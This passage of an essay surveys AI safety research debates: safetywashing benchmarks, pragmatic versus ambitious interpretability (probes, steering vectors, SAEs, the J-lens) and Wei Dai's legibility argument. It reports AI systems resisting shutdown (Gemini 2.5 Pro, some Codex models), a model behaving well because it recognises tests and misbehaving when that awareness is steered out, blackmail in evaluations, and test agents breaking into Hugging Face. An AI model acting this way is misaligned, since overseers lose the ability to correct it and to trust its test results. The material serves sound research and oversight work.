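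The rule would be easier to apply if people could measure which safety work raises capabilities. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, attempted something close to this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, and took each model's value on that combination as its capabilities score. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capabilities scores across models.

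Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities. Models with higher capabilities scores did better on the ETHICS benchmark of moral judgment, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on tests of how well a chatbot follows instructions. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as progress on safety, the practice that the paper's title calls "safetywashing." But scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text games, did not improve with capability. Safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons got worse, because more capable models have more of that knowledge.

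These results belong to the models of 2024 and earlier, and any of the correlations may have changed since, particularly where companies began training for the benchmark. The larger difficulty is that a correlation across models does not measure spillover at all. Suppose a model's safety score S depends on its capability C and on some safety method m that varies independently of C:

S = a·C + m

Across many models, the correlation between S and C is

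a·sd(C) / √(a²·var(C) + var(m))

where sd is the standard deviation, var is the variance, and a is positive. The correlation is high when models differ a lot in capability and little in safety method. Spillover is a different quantity, namely how much C rises when somebody improves m, and it appears nowhere in the expression. A safety method could raise S and leave C exactly where it was, even on a benchmark that tracks capability almost perfectly.

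The error can also go the other way. Teaching a chatbot not to insult its users may not improve its math score, so scores on an insult benchmark might not correlate with capability. But according to Habryka, control over what the model says is a large part of why ChatGPT could become a product.

The correlations do help to estimate counterfactual impact. If a safety score rises as models get bigger, companies will probably raise it without help from safety researchers, so a researcher who works on it should claim less credit. This is a reason to choose other problems even if the work has no spillover into capabilities.

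Before publishing a safety method, a laboratory can measure the technical part of its spillover by training the same model with and without the method and comparing the two on general tests. This comparison won't capture the effect of the customers and investors that the method attracts, which accounted for most of the weeks of speedup that Habryka and Christiano argued about.

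## Interpretability: full understanding or usable tools?

Commercial spillover dominated the argument over RLHF but hardly comes up in the argument over interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Both sides want to look inside models. Some researchers aim to understand neural networks completely, although they admit this may be impossible. Others would settle for a partial understanding if it gives them tools that work on today's models. Both sides can cite experiments, but much of their disagreement comes from how long each is prepared to wait for results.

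### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers. It keeps one long list, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer of the network reads from this list and adds to it. The numbers that a text produces are the model's *activations*. Anyone with full access to the model can record them all, but a number rarely means much on its own. Concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers. A model stores more concepts than each list has numbers, so the directions overlap.

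*Mechanistic interpretability* uses these internals to explain what the model does. Its simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations. To build one, a researcher records activations x from texts labelled, say, honest or dishonest, and finds the weights w and constant c that make this formula fit the labels best:

P(dishonest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

A *steering vector* changes the model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a vector v, and then adds some multiple of v while the model works on something else:

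x′ = x + α·v

A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

To use either tool, a researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite x as a longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f + g

Training adjusts E, e, D and g to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the entries of f). The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry of f will stand for one concept, and they check by reading the texts that activate it.

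A *circuit* is the set of components and connections in a model that carries out one particular computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, overwriting everything outside it with average values and checking whether the behaviour remains. Complete reverse-engineering would mean explaining everything a model does in terms of such circuits.

### The case for usable tools

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an earlier interview with Nanda, had already reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". In an 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he describes as simple and boring but effective.

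The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can work on future models directly, so the team picks a *proxy task*, an objective task on a present model that tracks progress towards the goal. It checks a proxy by asking whether success would convince the team that it had moved closer to the North Star. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that he wants a proxy task because it helps researchers avoid false beliefs, and a North Star because a true finding can still be useless.

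A proxy task can also test understanding. In one that the team admires, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But Google DeepMind points out that the second group had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. That method might not work on a model whose makers never meant to give it a hidden goal.

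The team's strongest evidence for working this way is its own experience with SAEs, on which it spent much of 2024. It judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations using few active entries. Suppose a model's prediction error is 3.0, rises to 5.0 when researchers delete one layer's activations, and is 3.4 when they replace those activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has then prevented (5.0 − 3.4) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 80%, of the increase in error caused by the deletion. A better SAE might prevent 85%, but the team could not tell from either number how well anyone understood the model.

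Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE entries would generalise better than an ordinary probe, because meaningful concepts should carry over to unfamiliar kinds of text more reliably than accidental patterns in the training examples. This can be tested by training both probes on the same texts and comparing them on texts of a different kind. The prediction seems to have been mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at helping to remove particular knowledge from a model. The announcement gives these results without figures and mentions a partial exception: SAEs did better at spotting personal information, but did worse when all the text was in English.

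Other researchers still dispute how well SAEs work for steering. A Stanford page on these methods cites *AxBench*, which found that simple baselines beat SAEs, and a reply that, judging by its title, argues SAEs can win. The DeepMind team's conclusion does not depend on who is right. The team thinks SAEs are good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, and credits them with the discovery that models represent whether they recognise a person or place. But it thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it. On that view, SAEs are useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them when that work could have gone elsewhere.

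The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model. For example, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

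### From 0% to 8%

The announcement's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for the idea of being evaluated, then subtracted it while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

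According to Google DeepMind, this shows that a very partial understanding can be enough, because Lindsey's team had only a rough idea of what was happening inside Sonnet. Google DeepMind also notes that SAEs did no better than the simple vector, although many researchers had worked on SAEs partly because they hoped to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

The 8% is less clear as evidence about Sonnet. The DeepMind team considers current alignment tests contrived and confounded, and notes in a footnote that the vector might contain some misalignment-related concepts as well as evaluation awareness. Subtracting it could then create the bad behaviour that the researchers thought they were uncovering. The team doubts that this happened, but Lindsey's experience, as described in the announcement, gives some reason to worry. Several vectors completely stopped the model from talking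 about being tested without making it blackmail anyone, and his team had to experiment further to find out why. A researcher who tries many vectors and keeps the one that produces blackmail may have found the vector that best hides the test, or the one that best provokes blackmail. The DeepMind team warns against choosing vectors by that result. One helpful control is to subtract vectors for unrelated concepts at the same strength. A similar rise in misbehaviour would suggest that steering itself was causing it.

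A commenter asked why Anthropic didn't steer the released model the other way, so that it always believed it was being tested. If that worked without making the model less capable, the measured rate would return to 0%. But the model's good behaviour would then depend on a false belief, which a more capable model might recognise as false.

For every proxy task, it is harder to tell whether such methods will keep working as models improve. Another commenter gave the example of prefilling, where researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This works well on current models, but the commenter expects smarter ones to detect the prefilling. He suggests building artificial test cases now, by teaching a model about prefilling and checking whether the method still works. Nanda's side prefers to study real behaviour in real models where it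 exists, because artificially trained models can have odd features that won't generalise. Both approaches would produce evidence, but neither can test the method on the future models it has to work on.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He wants full understanding partly because it can help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He also expects it to remain useful for longer, because people who know why an alignment method works have a better idea of which changes to the model would break it than people who know only that it seems to work.

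Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can check an explanation of a feature by writing down when it should be active, replacing the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and measuring how much worse the model performs. They can check a circuit by *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If performance collapses, the explanation is incomplete.

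Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become far simpler. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for a small grammatical task, working out that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It used more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. That makes at least 1,536 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the other main type of component. With a newer method that Gao worked on, researchers can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons, about 250 times fewer parts. He says a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

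The newer method also passes a slightly harder test, in which researchers overwrite the rest of the network with averages from the whole range of training text. Averages from the task alone, used in the easier test, could leak information about the task.

But the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's group trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret. Some of the gain therefore comes from studying an easier model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. Until somebody does so, the factor of 250 shows that very simple circuits can exist, but it is much weaker evidence that they exist in the models that companies sell.

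Gao also acknowledges that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of. He considers this good for the feedback loop, since methods still have a lot of room to improve. But a test on which every method scores zero cannot show which of two methods is better, so researchers have to rely on weaker tests and hope that progress on those eventually raises scores on the strict ones. The DeepMind team had a similar complaint about SAEs, whose scores improved for months without showing how close researchers were to their goal. Gao's weaker tests are better than reconstruction error because they check causal claims, but researchers still have to judge whether a circuit that passes them brings them any closer to understanding a large model.

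A commenter under Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent. He argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question about the model with certainty would require all that detail, because researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere undermines the answer. If they settle for good but uncertain arguments, they run into practical problems such as self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate for the part that researchers have removed and so spoil the experiment. He also asked why ambitious researchers who settle for such arguments shouldn't call their work pragmatic. Still, he liked most of the projects that Gao listed, wanted them to continue, and thought it quite plausible that he and Gao hardly disagreed about what anyone should do.

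### What "promising" means

A defender of ambitious work said something similar in the same comments. He thought pragmatic tools were great but would eventually stop helping, because using a signal from inside a model creates an incentive for the model, or pressure in training, to hide that signal. He thought a full understanding should be harder to evade. He didn't expect to disagree much with sceptics about how good the existing methods were, but he counted a method as promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited today.

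This puts the disagreement somewhere no interpretability experiment can reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pragmatic project will be ready in two years and will remove 1 percentage point of risk. An ambitious project will take ten years, has a one in four chance of working, and will remove 10 points if it does. Everyone accepts these figures and also gives a 90% chance that dangerous AI is more than two years away. The pragmatic project is then worth 0.9 points. The ambitious one is worth 2.5 points multiplied by the chance that dangerous AI is more than ten years away:

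- At 20%, it is worth 0.5 points, and the pragmatic project wins.
- At 36%, the two are equal.
- At 60%, it is worth 1.5 points, and the ambitious project wins.

Two researchers could agree about every method in the same papers and still make opposite choices. If AI systems could shorten the ten years to four, the calculation would change again.

The Google DeepMind team is unusually clear about its assumptions and lists the beliefs it considers "load-bearing". One is that the team's main priority is for AGI to go well. This is a value judgment, so a researcher who mainly wants to understand networks for their own sake is not making a factual mistake. The team says it would recommend roughly the same approach for other goals, but that North Stars would matter less to such a researcher.

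The team's approach also depends on the belief that work should pay off within about ten years. The team states this as a preference, but it is mostly a forecast. The team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful by then. It considers those scenarios the most important to influence and among the easiest to study, since current systems would more closely resemble the dangerous ones. The team adds that short feedback cycles would be worth having even if AGI were 20 years away, because research with feedback progresses faster for the same effort. People confident of very long timelines can therefore accept the method without sharing the team's urgency.

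| Claim in the pragmatic case | Kind | What could change someone's mind |
|---|---|---|
| The main aim is that AGI goes well | Value judgment | Argument about what matters |
| AGI has a substantial chance of arriving in 2–5 years | Strategic estimate | Trends in AI progress, which narrow the range but don't settle it |
| Research with frequent feedback progresses faster | Strategic estimate | The history of science, which is much better at recording successes than failures |
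| Methods that work on today's proxies will work on dangerous systems | Strategic estimate | Results on each new generation of models |
| A probe built on SAE entries generalises better than an ordinary one | Testable claim | A direct comparison on unfamiliar text |

The SAE experiments could settle only the last row, and the result went against SAEs. That result helped persuade the team to change direction, but only because the team already held the other beliefs. Someone who thought SAEs needed another eight years would see the same failed prediction as an early setback.

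The team's recommendation is also more modest than its title suggests. The team sees complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and wants the marginal researcher, meaning the next person deciding what to work on, to be more pragmatic. Its members disagree about how much weight to give pure curiosity. They expect basic science to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it, but they say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. A survey of who works on what would help with that, though it wouldn't show how many people should work on each approach.

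### Ngo's charge of marginalism

In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning itself. He argued that thinking in terms of theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. David Bau made a related argument at a machine learning conference the same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts that when asked for his opinion of the pragmatic post, he responded with the history of Venetian glassmaking, which he says went through a 17th-century transformation much like the one interpretability is going through now.

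Newton and Darwin are weak evidence, however. They show that great discoveries can come without a plan, but not how often curiosity leads to such discoveries, because nobody has heard of the curious people who spent ten years on something that led nowhere. Another commenter replied that curiosity was also a main driver of the AI progress that people now fear. Capability spillover is therefore a risk of basic science too, though advocates of pure understanding seldom count it.

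Ngo also accused much of the AI safety field of a "marginalist" mindset. He thought whole areas, including dangerous-capability tests and frightening demonstrations, no longer aimed to solve misalignment. He wrote that most of the field had drifted into producing persuasive material for politicians. He saw pragmatic interpretability as a step in the same direction, though a more principled one than his other examples.

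Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that many people believe such approaches can greatly reduce the risk. He thought that most progress in the world comes from them, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or controlling a model that might be hostile, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

Under this pressure, Ngo admitted that "marginalist" had mixed up two complaints. The first was about people who have stopped trying to make models more aligned and work mainly towards political results. The second was about people who do try, but through engineering rather than the science Ngo wants. He calls work scientific if it might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and if success would be recognisable in advance. Ambitious interpretability aims at this kind of science. Pragmatic interpretability is officially engineering, but Ngo suspects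 it may end up as persuasion. For example, work on stopping models from acting differently under test could help to fix them, or it could become a way to gather evidence for politicians and company leaders. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

Ngo and Shah still disagreed about whether engineering helps at all. Ngo thinks work has to aim at something principled to be robustly positive, and he would put only mechanistic interpretability and the theoretical study of agents in that category. He doesn't believe that everyone dies unless researchers understand intelligence deeply, but he isn't sure whether RLHF, capability tests or nearly all governance work are good, bad or neutral on balance. Shah accepts that any of these could backfire but expects that together they will reduce risk substantially.

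Shah saw two possible readings of Ngo's position. Ngo might estimate that the expected benefit is about zero, which would be a strategic disagreement with Shah. Or he might think it wrong to take actions with a real chance of backfiring even when they help on average, in which case the two disagree about how to make decisions, and better forecasts wouldn't resolve that. Ngo never quite chose between these. He said he was less willing than Shah to expect a broad group of engineering projects to improve things reliably. Shah replied that he gives any part of the field at least a 10% chance of making things worse, so he could agree with Ngo's statement and still support the work.

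Shah also argued that Ngo's views fit together badly, because Ngo puts the probability of catastrophe below 50%, and someone who thinks the odds are decent should expect ordinary engineering to help. Shah thinks of success as following an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which effort matters most in the middle. If P is the probability of success, the slope of the curve is P·(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 50% and about 0.05 at P = 5%. The same small improvement therefore raises the probability of success about five times as much at 50% as at 5%.

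Shah named some ways out. First, the world might already be either nearly safe or nearly doomed, without anyone knowing which. If there is a 70% chance that success is 99% likely and a 30% chance that it is 1% likely, the overall probability of success is still about 70%, but the slope is only about 0.01 in both cases, instead of the 0.21 that a single estimate of 70% would give. Second, people might have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. Shah thought few people really held such views. The second seems less unusual than he suggests, given how long people argued about whether RLHF had helped or harmed, and it is close to what Ngo says about his own confusion.

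### An assistant that does the understanding

Two weeks after Gao's reply, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposed a position between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. It credits pragmatic researchers with tying their work to real behaviour, and ambitious researchers with noticing that networks build complicated computations out of simpler parts, which an efficient explanation has to use. But it describes the ambitious programme as indirect and possibly impossible. It proposes training an AI assistant to understand the model on people's behalf.

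Researchers can train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning something important about a model's internals, such as predicting what will happen if someone changes an activation. They can then improve the assistant by adding data and computing power, as they do with other AI systems. One example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. Its encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and its decoder uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour. After training on a large amount of web text, the decoder also learns to answer people's questions. All its information about the activations comes from the list, so a person can inspect the list to see what an answer relied on.

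This changes what "full understanding" requires. Gao wants people to understand the network, while here the assistant may understand it and people check some of its answers. The proposal relies on a forecast that the understanding would become complete with enough data and a large enough assistant. It also requires people to trust answers about a dangerous model from an assistant they understand no better. The short list reduces that problem, but the labels on the concepts could still be wrong. For someone with short timelines, though, the proposal offers some of the ambitious programme's benefits without waiting for people to work through the network circuit by circuit.

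### What changed in 2026

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that pragmatic work serves neither understanding nor practical use well. Such work takes extra resources because it uses a model's internals, but it has to compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore the internals and need fewer resources. Yogesh says the projects that survive are the ones that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One of his examples is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The descriptions can include thoughts that aren't in the activations, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

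Anthropic published a result in July 2026 that does better on both counts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which shows what a model is disposed to say later on. The method asks how a tiny change to an activation h in a middle layer would change the activations at the last layer, at that point in the text and afterwards. It averages the answer over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J:

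J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. They take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

The words often name things that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown fabricated search results, its readings included "fake" and "injection" even when its answer didn't mention them. Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work, and their reviews appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal "Spanish" for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the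 word for hello, but kept writing in Spanish. The readable part accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, yet suppressing it impairs complex reasoning but not fluent speech.

Nanda, one of the reviewers, found the evidence for this internal working memory overwhelming and called it by far the most interesting claim in the paper. He was only "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens was useful in practice, and thought that, like SAEs, it was better for suggesting what might be going on in a model than for confirming it. He and two junior researchers replicated the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. They could not replicate the experiments on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made errors or because Qwen is weaker.

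His review is also relevant to the 8% figure. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the model's internal signs of recognising a test could bring out malicious behaviour, much as Lindsey's team had found by steering. Nanda expects the effect is partly real but considers this kind of experiment less reliable than the others, because removing a concept may only stop the model from writing certain words, and what a model writes early in an answer affects what it does later.

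Neither the paper nor the reviews report that anyone changed their agenda because of these results. Nanda wants to build a J-lens for auditing Gemini, which adds a tool to his existing programme. The paper also gives Gao little reason to change course. Nanda describes the J-lens as finding the variables a model stores but revealing little about how the model computes them, so it does not affect the strictest circuit tests. Gao had also already counted Anthropic's earlier circuit-tracing work as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to reach larger models. A pragmatic researcher can point out that the new method helps with audits, and an ambitious one that it came from trying to understand something. Both would have more reason to reconsider if the J-lens stopped working on a later model, particularly one that does more of its reasoning without words, where Nanda suspects it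 might.

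## Solving problems that decision-makers can already see

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving a safety problem can do net harm if company leaders and policymakers could already see it, even when the solution works as intended. His argument covers a large class of safety work and challenges an assumption shared by both sides of the interpretability dispute, that a method that works will make people safer.

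### From a solved problem to an earlier launch

Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if leaders and policymakers recognise it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let anyone else deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share, so there is a high risk that they will deploy anyway. He accepts that real problems lie on a spectrum and uses two groups only to keep the argument short. It goes like this:

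1. Leaders hold back a powerful system while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. Researchers solve that problem, which removes a reason for waiting.
3. Leaders deploy the system sooner than they otherwise would have.
4. The illegible problems remain, and the people working on them have lost time.

Dai concludes that, for anyone mainly worried about existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He compares it to capabilities research, which also leads to earlier deployment, and thinks the dispute over RLHF was probably an earlier instance of the same argument.

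Dai advises making illegible problems legible. He thinks this is almost as good as solving them, because leaders will then wait for a solution before launching. He ranks it above working on an illegible problem directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't recognise. Direct work can also become harmful once leaders recognise the problem, because solving it then clears the way for a launch. Dai thinks the team should at that point consider moving to a problem leaders still don't recognise.

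He arrived at the argument while trying to explain why he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said he wanted more philosophers in AI safety, but he realised that he had wanted them to work on the problems that companies were missing.

Several commenters asked for examples. The legible ones were easy, and Dai named models that say they want to cause human extinction or that help terrorists build bioweapons. He was reluctant to name illegible ones, because readers who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it. Five days later he published a list anyway, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes these:

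- Human morality often comes out of status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results. An AI that faithfully served such a morality might do terrible things.
- AI could give people enormous power, for example over space colonies or vast virtual worlds. That power might corrupt their values, or reveal that their values were never very good.
- AI systems might manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it.

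A model could pass every test for lying or for helping terrorists and still leave all three problems unsolved. One commenter thought most such problems could wait until companies had built an AI that accepts correction, since people could then fix its mistakes. He admitted that somebody would still have to decide when and how to correct it, and that the public might push to replace right answers with wrong ones, but he suspected this was easier to handle than Dai assumed. If he is right that the hidden problems can wait, losing time before deployment matters much less, and Dai's argument is much weaker.

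### Why success in the laboratory cannot answer him

Suppose researchers find a training method that stops models from helping anyone make a bioweapon, and every test confirms that it works. The researchers will take this as evidence that their work is useful. Dai can accept all their results and still reply that leaders now have one less reason to wait, and that more convincing results would lead them to launch even sooner.

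It helps to adapt the accounting used earlier. Leaving out opportunity cost, the net benefit of solving a visible problem is roughly

N = (1 − p)·v − p·x·h

where p is the probability that leaders would have held the system back until the problem looked solved. The number of percentage points of risk that the solution removes if they would not have waited is v. The work makes the problem look solved sooner by an amount of time x, and h is again the risk that each unit of lost time adds.

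If leaders would certainly have waited for a solution (p = 1), the system would have had one at launch anyway, and the work only brings the launch forward. The benefit is then −x·h, so a better method, which solves the problem sooner, does more harm. If leaders would certainly not have waited (p = 0), the work removes real risk without bringing the launch forward, and the benefit is v.

Suppose a solution removes 1 point of risk and arrives half a year earlier because of the work. If a year's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 points, x·h is also 1 point, and the work does net harm whenever p is above 50%. If a year's delay lowers it by 10 points, x·h is 5 points and the threshold falls to about 17%. Experiments can help estimate v and x, but not p, which depends on how leaders behave.

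The formula undervalues safety researchers' work in at least two situations. First, the leaders Dai describes wait until a problem *looks* solved to them, and a cosmetic fix might satisfy them as quickly as a real one. In that case, a team that supplies the real fix removes risk without bringing the launch forward. Second, something else may be delaying the launch. If a company can't finish building its system before 2030, solving a visible problem in 2028 rather than 2029 doesn't change the launch date. If three visible problems stand in the way, the date depends only on when the last one is solved.

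Even failed research can gain time. A commenter pointed to work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's rules. If attackers keep beating every defence in published tests, policymakers have better grounds for caution than before anyone tried to build defences.

### The halt assumption

The argument depends on step 1, the assumption that powerful decision-makers will want to halt AI development if it is clear that alignment problems remain unsolved. A commenter who called this "the halt assumption" was a little sceptical of it, because such problems clearly did remain and he couldn't see anyone powerful moving to halt anything. He noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler".

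Other commenters went further. One expected competition to make companies deploy a system even after someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. On that view, the leaders already understand the problem and accept the risk, so explaining it more clearly won't help. Another compared AI with ordinary software. Since applications moved from CDs to servers, companies have released them early and fixed the faults after users found them.

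A defender of the assumption replied that current releases aren't very dangerous. A leader who ships a chatbot with known faults might still refuse to ship something that could kill people. This is reasonable, but it also means that leaders' current behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would release a system that dangerous.

Dai instead suggested that anyone who doubts that leaders stop for legible problems could replace "legible" with "actually likely to hold back deployment". The conclusion still follows for those problems, but the argument becomes much narrower. It began as an objection to a large part of safety research, and it now applies only to problems that actually delay launches, which might be very few.

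One commenter applied this to Carlsmith's new job. He thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This means p is close to zero in the formula, while v is not. If Carlsmith stayed away, the commenter argued, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. He also disputed Dai's condition that other things are equal, arguing that problems tend to become easier to work on as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate them and test solutions. He thought safety work was probably most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when most of the worst problems will be visible, although he admitted that more people will be working on them by then.

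If the halt assumption is false, following Dai's advice could do harm. The commenter who pointed out this assumption described a world in which leaders don't stop and the visible problems are mostly the important ones. In that world, following the advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation. One reader has already reported caring slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats after reading the post.

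### Replies that leave the assumption alone

Dai anticipated the reply that basic solutions have to come first, which is Christiano's argument for RLHF. In Dai's terms, solving a hidden problem may require solving visible ones first. He questions how strong this dependency is and how promising the later methods are. He would also ask Christiano whether working on some even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable. That question matters much more for a researcher who could do either kind of work than for an engineer who is good at training models but has no particular gift for moral philosophy.

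Others objected that legibility comes in degrees. If leaders half understand a problem, a team trying to solve it may be best placed to explain it to them, because its work will produce demonstrations and measurements. Legibility also depends on the audience. A problem can be familiar to safety researchers, unknown to engineers at the same company and meaningless to a minister. One commenter suggested that Dai and the people who study current models might agree on the principle but disagree about which problems leaders can see. Dai thinks leaders already recognise most of the problems those researchers work on. The researchers may think leaders don't yet, but will by the time the systems are dangerous, so the useful work is to have solutions ready. A survey of executives and officials could test part of this by asking which problems would make them postpone a launch, though their answers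 may not predict what they do.

Work inside the AI companies is an especially hard case. A comment under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* says that alignment work there is almost by definition work on legible problems, except for people who can explain why theirs is not and people trying to make hidden problems visible to their colleagues. Someone who joins to make hidden problems visible may still spend most of their time on what the company wants fixed.

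John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distrusted the form of Dai's argument, which was that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly to the improvement. He mentioned the standard answer to such arguments, "good things are good", but didn't fully endorse it. Dai replied that a capabilities researcher could say the same, since nearly everyone wants AI that is eventually both safe and powerful. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capabilities research directly builds a dangerous thing, whatever anyone does next. Dai answered that even a dangerous system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that a theoretical advance doesn't build anything.

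Dai is right that both arguments depend on how other people respond, but they don't depend on it equally. A more capable system can go wrong even when its developers are trying to be careful, whereas a safety method shortens the wait only if leaders had been waiting for it. "Good things are good" is best understood as a warning that forecasts of other people's bad reactions are unreliable, and the halt assumption is one of those forecasts.

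Wentworth has a separate objection to work on legible problems that does not depend on the halt assumption. He worries less about leaders becoming overconfident and launching early than about the methods themselves, which he thinks often make the hidden problems worse. His main example is RLHF, which trains for approval.

This version is easier to test. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same hidden fault, apply the safety method to one of them, and ask examiners who don't know which is which to find the fault in both. If the fault is harder to find in the treated copy, that supports Wentworth's view of that method. The experiment wouldn't cover faults that nobody has thought to plant, but it could produce evidence against one side, which no experiment can do in the argument over launch dates.

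OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows the kind of pattern Dai fears. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model its most aligned so far and found it more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope, but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The report does not show that alignment training made the model harder to monitor. OpenAI also noticed the problem and published it, so it is not well hidden by Dai's definition.

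### What companies did in 2026

When Dai wrote his post, in November 2025, people had few cases against which to check the halt assumption. The following year supplied several.

Company policies differed. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* comes close to turning the assumption into a rule for a few named risks. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. Semafor's February 2026 article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

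OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused deployment-focused training for two weeks in August and restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after setting new requirements. Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

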